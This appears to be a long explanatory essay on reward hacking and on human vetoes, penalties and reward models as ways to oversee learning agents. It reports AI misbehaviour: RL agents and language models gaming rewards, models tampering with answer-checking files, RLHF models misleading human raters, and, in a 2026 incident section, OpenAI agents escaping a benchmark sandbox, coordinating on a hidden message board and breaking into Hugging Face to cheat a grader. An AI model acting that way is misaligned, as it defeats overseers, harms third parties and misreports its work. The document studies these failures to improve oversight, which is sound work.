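A veto therefore limits the harm from each attempt, while a penalty gives the agent a reason to stop trying. An overseer with only a veto has to keep blocking as long as the agent keeps learning. If the agent tries a million times and the overseer catches 99 per cent of the attempts, 10,000 still succeed. HIRL used both a veto and a penalty. In this example, if a blocked agent received −10 instead of the payoff from honest work, the threshold would be 0.3, the same as under a penalty alone, and any attempts the agent still made would do less harm.

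A higher penalty lowers the threshold. With P = 100, hacking stops being worthwhile once the detector catches about 5.5 per cent of attempts. But detectors also raise false alarms. If one in ten honest attempts brought the same penalty, honest work would earn an average reward of −6.4, and the agent would do better by doing nothing.

How a penalty combines with the reward also matters. If an agent that is caught keeps H but has P subtracted, even perfect detection deters it only when P is larger than H − V. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a language model, where weak penalties left hacking worthwhile and strong ones cut it to 1–5 per cent of passing solutions.

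No penalty is large enough to deter an exploit when q is zero. If no person or detector can recognise the exploit, the agent keeps the full reward from it under a penalty, a veto or both. The Road Runner agent came close to this situation in the top corner of the screen.

Penalties have an advantage over vetoes when people recognise reward hacking late. A veto is useless once the action has taken effect, but a person can still penalise an episode after watching how it ended. For example, the NetHack researchers could have penalised the yellow mold trick in further training once they had seen the recordings. Penalising afterwards works only if the harm from the early attempts is tolerable.

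### A penalty that the agent forgot

The calculation assumes that an agent will keep avoiding an action once it has learned to. Saunders and colleagues tested this assumption with the comparison agent in the Atari experiments. A person first blocked all its catastrophes, as in HIRL. After the blocking ended, the agent could cause catastrophes but received a penalty for each one.

In Pong and Road Runner, the researchers made the penalty larger than the highest return an agent had achieved in an episode, so that an agent could never gain overall by causing a catastrophe to earn more points later. They could not do this in Space Invaders, because the learning algorithm there clipped every reward to +1 or −1. Agents trained with penalties caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without any oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

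The result in Pong is the most puzzling, since entering the forbidden zone earned no reward. The researchers considered two explanations. The agent chose its actions at random from learned probabilities, so it might occasionally have picked a very unlikely one. Or it might have undergone catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it trains on new experience. An agent that stays out of the forbidden zone stops receiving penalties for entering it, so it can gradually forget to avoid the zone until it enters again and has to relearn.

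To decide between these explanations, the researchers switched off the randomness and the learning separately. They ran the HIRL agent with the Blocker still active and counted its attempted catastrophes, which would have happened without the Blocker.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode of Pong | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses at random from its learned probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
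| Agent always takes the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

In normal training, the agent attempted a catastrophic action about once every 80 episodes. The rate was even higher when the randomness was removed but the agent was still learning. It fell only when the learning stopped, and it reached zero when the randomness was removed too. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion, which is suitably low, and 0.3, which makes another attempt very likely.

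This is strong evidence for forgetting, though it comes from one game and one learning algorithm. Penalties can come closer to working in other settings. Abel and colleagues compared blocked and unblocked agents in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, where the forbidden action was moving the paddle too fast. A program did the blocking, since it could read the speed directly. After 400,000 actions, the agent that received only penalties was performing almost as well as the blocked one. But its total return over those actions was about five times worse, because it had to break the speed limit many times to learn about it.

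Forgetting a penalty matters more when the forbidden action is an exploit, because an agent that tries it again may find a version that the detector misses and earn a reward for it. A large penalty therefore cannot replace blocking while the agent is still learning.

### Shaping rewards for language models

Recent work on language models includes penalties for a known type of hack and a method that requires no description of the hack.

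*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested reward shaping on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file that checked the answer. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first imitated examples of which 1.2 per cent were hacks, and it ended up hacking about 96 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed the reward to 1 for a real solution, 1 − p for a hack and 0 for a failure. Penalties p of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought hacking below 20 per cent, and the model kept getting better at solving the puzzle.

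A hack still received more reward than a failure under this scheme, so training would have kept favoring cheating in a model that could not solve the puzzles. The penalties probably worked because this model could learn to get the full reward without cheating.

Detection was also unusually easy because the model was supposed to fill in only its answer in the puzzle file. Every hack changed something else, either the numbers or target in that file or the code that checked the answer, so simply comparing the files before and after would reveal it. The penalty covers any new way of tampering with these parts, but it does not directly cover a hack that leaves them intact.

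The largest penalty also indirectly reduced the hacking rate from 0.38 to 0.15 on a separate set of programming problems, where the typical hack was to copy expected answers from the visible tests. But the rate had been only 0.03 before any of this training, so the penalty seems to have kept the model from learning much of the hacking, though not all of it.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried reward shaping in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained language models to write answers that would score highly on a reward model, a learned function that predicts human judgements. When they used the scores directly to train Google's Gemma2-2B, the scores kept rising while the answers became very bad. Another language model compared these answers with those Gemma2-2B gave before this training and, after adjusting for length, preferred the new ones in only 0.1 per cent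 of cases.

Their method, Preference as Reward, compares the score r of each answer with the score r_ref of a reference answer to the same question. The model receives

1/(1 + e^−(r − r_ref)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5. One that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88, and one that scores 5 points higher earns 0.993. Going from 5 points to 10 adds less than 0.007, so the model gains almost nothing by pursuing extreme scores. With this change, the judge preferred the new answers in 70.8 per cent of cases.

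The method changes which policy is optimal without anyone describing an exploit. Suppose one policy's answers score 10 points above the reference half the time and 4 points below it otherwise, while another's always score 2 points above. The erratic policy has the higher average, 3 against 2. After the transformation, it averages about 0.51 and the steady policy 0.88, so training favours the steady one. Fu and colleagues needed only a general suspicion that very high scores are unreliable. The method can therefore discourage unforeseen exploits that depend on extreme scores, which neither a list of forbidden actions nor a detector for known hacks could do.

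Part of the improvement may have little to do with the incentive to hack, because very large rewards also destabilise the critic, a second network that predicts the return during training. The method helped less with a learning algorithm that has no critic. It also made little difference to Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not collapsed without it. All the experiments used conversational data. Fu and colleagues report that the method had only a limited effect on the quality of the best model from each training run. Its main benefit was to make good performance last longer, which made it easier to decide when to stop training.

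The method does not stop an exploit that scores only slightly higher than honest work. The transformed reward still rises with the original score, so a misleading answer that the reward model scores higher than an honest one still earns more. It also would not help with a programming task that a model either passes or fails, because any transformation of this kind would still give a pass a higher reward than a failure. o3's stand-in for the evaluator, which always reported success, would still have earned the higher reward.

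## Blocking compared with reward modelling

Shaping and blocking both start from a reward function that somebody wrote. Reward modelling replaces it with a learned function that predicts people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. If people dislike an exploit that nobody foresaw, the agent's reward for it should fall, but only after the exploit has happened and people have seen it.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

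Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the score. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted, and an ordinary learning algorithm adjusted its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The person could also call them equally good or impossible to compare.
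3. The reward model, a neural network, trained on all the comparisons so far, and its updated predictions became the agent's reward.

To learn from comparisons, the model needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that it predicts for the two clips, summed over every step. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

P₁ = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

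Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, and totals of 3 and 1 give 0.88. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win. Training uses the same measure of error as for the Blocker, which here becomes

−[μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂],

where P₂ is 1 − P₁. If the person preferred the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. The values swap if the person preferred the second clip, and both are 0.5 for a tie. When the model predicts 0.88 for the first clip, its error is 0.13 if the person agrees and 2.13 if the person chooses the other, so surprising choices have the most influence. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because people make slips even when one clip is obviously better.

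The method needs little human time. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience, and contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, though nobody had written a reward function for the task.

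### What happened when the comparisons stopped

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. A program that knew the true score had made these comparisons, so human error cannot explain the failure. The researchers concluded that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behaviour changed after the comparisons ended. The fixed Blocker in Road Runner had a similar weakness, since it learned from a beginner's play and then had to judge a more skilled agent.

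A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), tested fixed reward models more directly. The researchers froze reward models from successful runs of nine games and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes in the reward models, and their predicted rewards rose dramatically while their real scores collapsed.

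When the comparisons continued throughout training, Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in the real score but no persistent reward hacking. An agent that exploits a loophole produces clips of itself doing so, and once a judge marks those clips as worse, the reward model can correct its prediction, even if nobody foresaw the loophole. But in most of these experiments the judge was again a program with access to the game's score. The experiments are therefore good evidence that fresh comparisons can close a loophole the judge recognises, but much weaker evidence that a person would recognise it.

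The correction also depends on how often the exploit occurs. Suppose it takes up 1 per cent of the agent's play and a person compares 100 randomly chosen pairs of clips. The chance that at least one of the 200 clips shows the exploit is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If the exploit takes up only 0.01 per cent of play, the chance is about 2 per cent. Raters will therefore probably see an exploit that the agent relies on, but they could easily miss one that it has used once.

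### Judging before or after the action

| | Veto | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| When the person judges | Before the action takes effect | After the action |
| What the person sees | The situation and the proposed action | The behaviour and its immediate results |
| Role of the written reward | It still guides the agent, within limits that the overseer sets | None |
| First use of an unforeseen exploit | The overseer can stop it | It goes ahead |
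| What someone or something must check | Every action | A sample of clips |

Raters who judge afterwards can replay a clip or slow it down without slowing the agent, and several people can share the work. They also see what an action led to, which would help with the NetHack agent that ate a yellow mold and later met a hallucinated Oracle. But a clip of one or two seconds would show only one of those events. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so catching exploits that unfold slowly would take more of the raters' time.

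Reward modelling replaces the written reward, which removes its loopholes but also discards whatever it got right. The CoastRunners boat would earn nothing for hitting targets in the lagoon unless the raters liked that behaviour. The raters' mistakes can also create new problems. In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human raters tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. These well-meant choices created "reward pits" where the agent got stuck repeating useless behaviour. An overseer with a veto has an easier job, because the agent still learns to play from the score and the overseer only has to recognise what is unacceptable.

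Like a penalty after the fact, correction is good enough only if the early occurrences do little harm. The agent must also repeat the behaviour often enough for raters to see and recognise it. The boat's circling meets both conditions, but an attack on an outside system, like the one on Hugging Face, would do its harm before anyone compared two clips.

### Using vetoes to train a reward model

A veto is also a judgement about behaviour, so it can help to train a reward model. Saunders and colleagues stored the overseer's decisions to train the Blocker, and the same records could serve both purposes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide a general way to do this. They interpret many kinds of human behaviour, including pushing a robot away or turning it off, as choices that reveal something about the reward the person has in mind. An overseer who replaces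 action a with a safe action a\* has, on this interpretation, chosen a\* over a. The comparison formula then gives

P(block) = exp(r(a\*)) / [exp(r(a\*)) + exp(r(a))],

where r is the reward model's prediction for each action. Every block pushes r(a) down relative to r(a\*).

Actions the overseer allows are harder to interpret. An allowed action may be excellent or barely tolerable, and if it is an exploit the overseer failed to recognise, it will appear in the records as acceptable. The overseer may also allow an action because intervening takes effort. *MILE* (2025), a method for training robots, models a person as more likely to intervene when they expect a bad outcome and when intervening takes little effort. If intervening is tiring, a lack of vetoes is poor evidence that the person approved.

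Vetoes alone also give an agent too little information about the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents that receive a reward of −1 when a person presses an emergency stop and 0 otherwise. In a simulated landing task, the stop came only when the craft descended too quickly near the ground. An agent trained with an existing method that only avoided stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it never landed, even though it completely satisfied the overseer. Stops would fully specify the task only if the person stopped every action except the best one.

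Pronovost and colleagues solved this by adding a penalty for departing from an earlier policy that had already learned something about landing. A written reward could supply the missing information instead, as in HIRL, but then the agent could again exploit any flaws in that reward.

Timing is another difficulty, because a person often steps in only after several bad moves. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, penalises the last few moves before a person takes over, with the largest penalty on the final one. It does this only for the first few interventions in an episode, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for the task. A similar rule might discourage an exploit whose steps each look innocent, such as the StarCraft agents' drift out of the area where they controlled their units. It would also penalise some moves unrelated to the exploit.

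### Outcomes that must never occur

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argued for reward modelling as a general way to make agents follow their users' intentions. It acknowledged that feedback on past behaviour comes only after the fact, which is unacceptable if a robot might injure someone or a cooking robot might use a poisonous ingredient. To prevent such outcomes, people have to express disapproval beforehand.

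They proposed several ways to do this. People could judge imagined situations shown in generated videos or described in words. An agent that plans with a model of its environment could apply the reward model to the futures it predicts and reject a plan before acting on it. Other agents could search for weaknesses in the reward model, and people could label the failures and add them to the training data. The first two ideas work only if the reward model is accurate about situations the agent has never visited, and the Pong experiment gives a reason to doubt that it will be.

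Leike and colleagues also proposed learning constraints that block actions, citing HIRL as an example. They thought the techniques for training a reward model should also work for training a blocker. They argued that blocking can work better than a large penalty, but that people have to understand which actions can lead to an unacceptable outcome, whereas a rater only has to judge the outcome. In complicated tasks, people might need help from other agents trained with reward modelling on simpler tasks.

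These research proposals were not backed by experiments, but it is sensible to use a reward model for ordinary performance and a blocker for a few intolerable outcomes. The combination may not stop an unforeseen exploit that does permanent harm the first time. The reward model could be trained against the exploit only after the harm was done, and the blocker would stop it only if it resembled something that people had already judged.

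### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, tried to fill this gap without asking people for more judgements. Their agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. Designers usually write a reward with certain situations in mind and check that it produces good behaviour there, so the reward is strong evidence about what they wanted in those situations but weak evidence about what they wanted in others.

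Let w\* stand for the reward the designer really wants and w̃ for the one the designer writes. The method assumes that

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(βV),

where V is the true reward that an agent following w̃ would be expected to earn in the designer's test environment. The number β is higher for a more competent designer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives a probability for each possible w\*. If two possible rewards would produce the same behaviour in the test environment, the agent should consider them about equally likely, even if they disagree about something that was never there.

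Suppose a designer tests a robot on dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. The robot can reach its target in 4 steps by crossing one square of lava, or in 8 steps by going round. Each step loses 1 point. The written reward gives lava no value of its own, but the designer's tests fit a true value of −10, 0 or +10 equally well.

| True value of lava | Return from crossing | Return from going round |
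|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that followed the written reward literally would cross the lava. A robot that was uncertain about the true reward but maximised the average over the possibilities would also cross it, so uncertainty alone does not protect the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their agent choose the route with the best worst-case reward, which goes around the lava.

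"Inverse Reward Design" tested a cautious agent in a grid world called Lavaland. Apart from the target, the designer's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test map. To imitate reward hacking, the experiment used two sensors that had always agreed on the designer's map. On the test map, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. An agent that trusted the written reward could go to the lava, while the cautious agent went to the square that both sensors identified as the target.

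In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. The cautious agent still avoided lava much better than the literal one when the reward depended directly on those numbers. Every method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted squares into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as the target. The experiment used simulated designers whose mistakes followed a simple pattern, and real designers may make mistakes that are harder to handle.

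This result is promising for unforeseen hazards because the agent can avoid one the first time it meets it, with nobody watching. But for the same reason, it would also avoid something good that the designer hadn't foreseen, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested asking the designer follow-up questions. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues developed this idea in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), where the designer compares possible reward functions, chosen because the comparison should reveal the most about the true reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with cautious planning, including a version that plans for the worst of 100 sampled reward functions.

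Inverse reward design is much less useful when the exploit consists of familiar actions in a familiar place, because it assumes that the written reward works well in the environment the designer wrote it for. In CoastRunners, the reward failed in the game the agent was learning. An agent using the method there would treat the score as good evidence of what its designers wanted in that game, and might conclude that they wanted it to circle the lagoon.

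### Hacking the reward model

The main objection to reward modelling is that the learned reward can itself be exploited. Wherever the reward model overestimates how much people would like some behaviour, the agent has an incentive to behave that way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to a question. Two ordinary answers have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a language model initially gives each of them 49 per cent of the time. It gives a bad answer, with a true quality of 0.4, the other 2 per cent of the time.

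The reward model's score is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature. Suppose this feature is 1 for the bad answer and 0 for the others. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the reward model ranks the ordinary answers correctly but puts the bad one first. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ makes training favour high-scoring answers more strongly.

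| Strength of training | Share of bad answers | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| λ = 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild training helps because it mostly moves the model from the mediocre answer to the good one. Stronger training moves it to the bad answer, so quality falls while the score keeps rising.

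Experiments with language models show the same pattern. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes work in which researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained a policy to maximise the score from a smaller reward model. The gold score rose at first and then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports this rise and fall across training methods and model sizes. The collapse of Gemma2-2B in the 2025 experiment by Fu and colleagues was an extreme case.

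Measuring such failures requires a better judge than the one that supplies the reward. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines hacking as behaviour that raises the training reward while lowering the "true" reward. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini supplied the training reward, and the stronger GPT-5 made most of the other measurements. The researchers checked the AI judges against 120 labels from each of two people. A developer who already uses the best available judge for training has no stronger one to reveal the problem.

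People can be poor judges too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a language model's answers were correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses reward modelling to train language models, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on a reading test and 18.3 per cent on programming problems. The researchers had not tried to make the model deceptive.

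More time does not always help people find a model's errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. It also notes that companies often pay raters per example, which rewards rushing.

One reply from defenders of reward modelling is to keep collecting comparisons, as in the Atari experiments. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work on language models in which repeated retraining on fresh feedback slowed the decline, though each round helped less than the one before. Another common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving too far from the original model, which corresponds to a larger λ in the example above. A λ of 0.1 would have worked well there, but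 a developer who saw only the scores could not have known when to stop.

Developers can also penalise behaviour for which the reward estimate is less trustworthy, using methods described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Disagreement among several reward models is one sign that an estimate may be wrong. If three models give an ordinary answer 3 points each and an odd one 9, 2 and 1, the odd answer has the higher average, but an agent that uses the lowest score will reject it. This fails if all three models give the odd answer 9. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that even reward models with different initial training share some failures, so combining them reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

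These replies are strongest when the reward model has learned the raters' judgements incorrectly. They help much less when the raters themselves are wrong, because fresh comparisons will repeat the error and several reward models may all learn it. Casper and colleagues think careless mistakes can be fixed within RLHF, but consider the possibility of misleading people a fundamental limitation. The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object fooled raters because they had a flat view of a three-dimensional scene. A second camera might have exposed the trick, but a veto based on the same view would not have stopped it, since the overseer would have seen a hand moving towards the object and let it continue.

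## What a person can recognise, how soon and at what cost

An overseer with a veto, unlike a rater who compares clips, has to judge each action before it takes effect, for as long as the agent runs. The first three premises of the argument for the veto assume that a person can do this, even for an exploit that nobody imagined.

### Recognising what nobody specified

Judging a proposed action is often easier than specifying the right one in advance, because the overseer has only one situation and one action to consider. Saunders and colleagues relied on this when they let the overseer decide what counts as a catastrophe. They thought hand-written rules could not keep up with complex settings where accidents take many forms.

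Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two incidents inside the company that fit this argument well. In one, the coding assistant Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, a user wanted read-only access to billing records, and the assistant tried to use a role with full control of the account. A designer is unlikely to have written a rule about failed uploads, but anyone who knew the task and read the proposed command could have objected. In fact, a classifier stopped both actions.

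Neither incident was a reward hack, and in both the danger was visible in the command, whereas many exploits just look odd. When OpenAI reviewed how its models had cheated during training, it noted that hidden efficiencies and shortcuts can be exactly what a developer wants from an intelligent agent, which makes it hard to distinguish them from cheating. An overseer who has never seen a particular trick has to decide whether it is cheating or ingenuity, and can mistake either for the other.

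### Move 37

The best-known example of people misjudging an ingenious action is from a five-game Go match in March 2016 between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

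Later analysis supports the move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later program, would have played the same move after first exchanging one pair of moves.

Nobody had a veto in that match, but suppose an overseer had watched AlphaGo in training with instructions to stop blunders. The overseer would probably have blocked Move 37 and substituted a conventional move, and a penalty would have taught the program to avoid such moves. The overseer would never have learned of the error, because the evidence for the move appeared only a hundred moves later. Researchers may find a missed exploit in the recordings, but the recordings would not show what a blocked move would have led to.

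More time to think might have helped. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who had advised AlphaGo's developers, was also puzzled at first, but after about ten seconds he began to see how the move connected with the stones around it. But ten seconds is a long time for an overseer with millions of actions to check, and few overseers have a champion's skill at the task they oversee.

Blocking every unusual-looking move would not solve the problem. Lee won the fourth game with the help of his 78th move, which Google also rated at 1 in 10,000. An overseer who blocked every move that a human would play less than one time in 1,000 would have stopped both players' most celebrated moves.

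Go is also an easier case than most because its rules determine who has won. If a strange move wins, it was a good move, and nobody needs to judge it separately. The veto is meant for tasks where the score is unreliable. In those tasks, people can't tell from a high score whether a strange action is another Move 37 or another boat circling a lagoon.

The overseer therefore has to trade missed exploits against blocked discoveries. Let p be the probability that an odd-looking action is an exploit, L the loss from allowing an exploit, and D the loss from blocking a legitimate action. Blocking is the better choice when

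pL > (1 − p)D, or p > D/(L + D).

If allowing an exploit does as much harm as blocking a legitimate action, the overseer should block only actions that are more likely than not to be exploits. If it does 99 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Suppose the overseer reviews 1,000 unusual proposals, each with a 2 per cent chance of being an exploit. If the harms are equal, the overseer should allow them all, and about 20 exploits will succeed. If an exploit does 99 times as much harm, the overseer should block them all, which stops the 20 or so exploits along with about 980 legitimate actions, including any discoveries.

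HIRL, the scheme from the Atari experiments, avoids some of this difficulty by reserving the veto for actions that are unacceptable under any circumstances. An overseer following that rule would have allowed Move 37, since even a real blunder in Go does no harm, but might also have allowed the boat's circling. Blocking only disasters lets through many exploits that only waste the agent's time.

### The last moment for a veto

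A person may recognise an exploit too late to stop it. The forbidden outcomes in the Atari experiments were all locally avoidable, meaning that a different action at the last moment could avert them. In Pong, for example, the paddle can always move up just before it would enter the forbidden zone.

Losing a point in Pong often isn't locally avoidable. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, it may be too late to reach it, and the decisive error may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent the loss, an overseer would have to spot that error when it happened, which takes the kind of skill at the game that HIRL was supposed to make unnecessary. Saunders and colleagues expected HIRL to be less useful for outcomes like this.

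In driving, an overseer can veto some collisions in time but not others. A car travelling at 25 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 62.5 metres to stop. If the overseer takes 0.8 seconds to react, the car travels another 20 metres first, for a total of 82.5 metres. A veto on "keep going" therefore works if the obstacle is 100 metres away but fails if it is 50 metres away, unless there is room to swerve. Researchers cannot slow down traffic to give the overseer more time. They can slow down a game or a computer task, but this also slows learning.

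Local avoidability concerns what the agent could still do. It doesn't guarantee that the overseer can see any reason to object. Imagine an agent that must write a program to predict house prices and earns a reward for accuracy on a hidden test. It proposes three steps, some hours apart:

1. Copy all the data files, including the test answers, into a backup folder.
2. Tidy up, and rename the backup folder "examples".
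3. Train the program on everything in "examples".

The program then gets a perfect score because it has memorised the answers. The outcome was locally avoidable, since blocking the third step would have prevented it. But an overseer who sees only the current situation and the proposed action, as the Blocker in HIRL does, would find an ordinary training command and an ordinary folder. Backing up files and tidying are also sensible. The overseer would see a reason to object only if they remembered the first step when judging the third.

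Giving the overseer a record of earlier actions helps, but it makes the work harder. A run of 200 actions contains 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three, any of which could be a harmful combination, and nobody would check them one by one. However, the overseer can stop a long plan by blocking a single necessary step that looks wrong by itself, so step-by-step review is weakest against plans in which every step looks routine.

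### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face included some steps that looked routine and others that were plainly wrong. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each of the benchmark's 898 tasks required an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of text. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. They escaped through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied software packages. They then used leaked credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers, where they expected to find material on the benchmark.

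OpenAI (2026) first reported, on 21 July, that the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database to cheat. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a different explanation, which iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* described as a change of story. Most of the agents already had the right answers, which they had also obtained by cheating. Some had read the benchmark's published code and concluded that the grader would check how they had found each answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include the check, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores. The incident is still a reward hack, because in both accounts the agents were trying to get credit for work they had not done.

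Neither account mentions anyone assigned to approve the agents' actions before they took effect. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Its customers can use an "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks risky actions before they run, but the evaluation did not use it. OpenAI also did not run its monitors on these evaluations. Monitors are automated detectors that look for unwanted behaviour in a model's written reasoning as well as its actions.

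OpenAI's staff could still stop a whole run, and they had several opportunities before the break-in of 11–13 July.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the package service | On-call staff advised that the run need not be stopped |
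| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service | Staff took the service offline and repaired it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Staff stopped the evaluations and connected them with the break-in the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's report as describing a failure to notice several warning signs or act on them. The decision most relevant to a human veto came on 27 June, when on-call staff let the run continue even though responders had already worked out that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff had the facts and the power to stop the run, but misjudged how serious the behaviour was.

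Nobody held a veto on individual actions, so the incident does not show that one would have failed. OpenAI's later tests suggest that it might have worked. The auto-review model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried it on, and the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it knew about the incident, so a monitor built in June might have done worse.

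An overseer's verdict would also have depended on which step they were asked to judge. Running commands on another company's servers is easy to condemn. But the message board began on 12 May, when one agent left a note in the package service asking others for a missing file. The agent used credentials that OpenAI had given it and didn't break into anything. An overseer could easily have allowed this, and if each agent had its own overseer, the person who saw the note might never have seen what other agents did with the board.

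By the later stages, a person would have had little time to react. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and it is working towards automatic shutdowns.

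### The price of watching

Someone has to be watching when the recognisable step arrives, and Saunders and colleagues worked out what that costs. If a person takes t seconds to judge each observation and has to judge N_all of them, the total time is t × N_all. What matters for training a Blocker, however, is how many examples of catastrophes the person collects. Call that number N, and let ρ be the number of observations per catastrophe, so that N_all = ρ × N. The cost is then

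C = t × ρ × N.

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 of them. This gives

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds,

or about 4.4 hours. That was affordable only because a beginner blunders so often. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone and ρ had risen to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent like that would take 9.6 million seconds, about 110 days without sleep or more than 300 working days of eight hours. So the better an agent learns from its early vetoes, the more expensive it becomes to collect further examples.

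By the same formula, faster labelling could cut the 110 days to about 14 at best, because people need at least 0.1 seconds to judge anything. Saunders and colleagues hoped for larger savings from classifiers that learn from fewer examples (a smaller N) and from agents that encounter many catastrophes early on (a smaller ρ). They also suggested having people explain why an action was catastrophic. Each label would then take longer, but the Blocker might need fewer of them.

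For an unforeseen exploit, nobody knows ρ in advance, and the first example may come very late. The Road Runner agent found its way of dying in the top corner after 16 million frames. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds a frame, an overseer would have had to watch for about 148 days to see it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. The researchers estimated that overseeing this would take a year or more. At the Pong rate, it would take about two and a half years.

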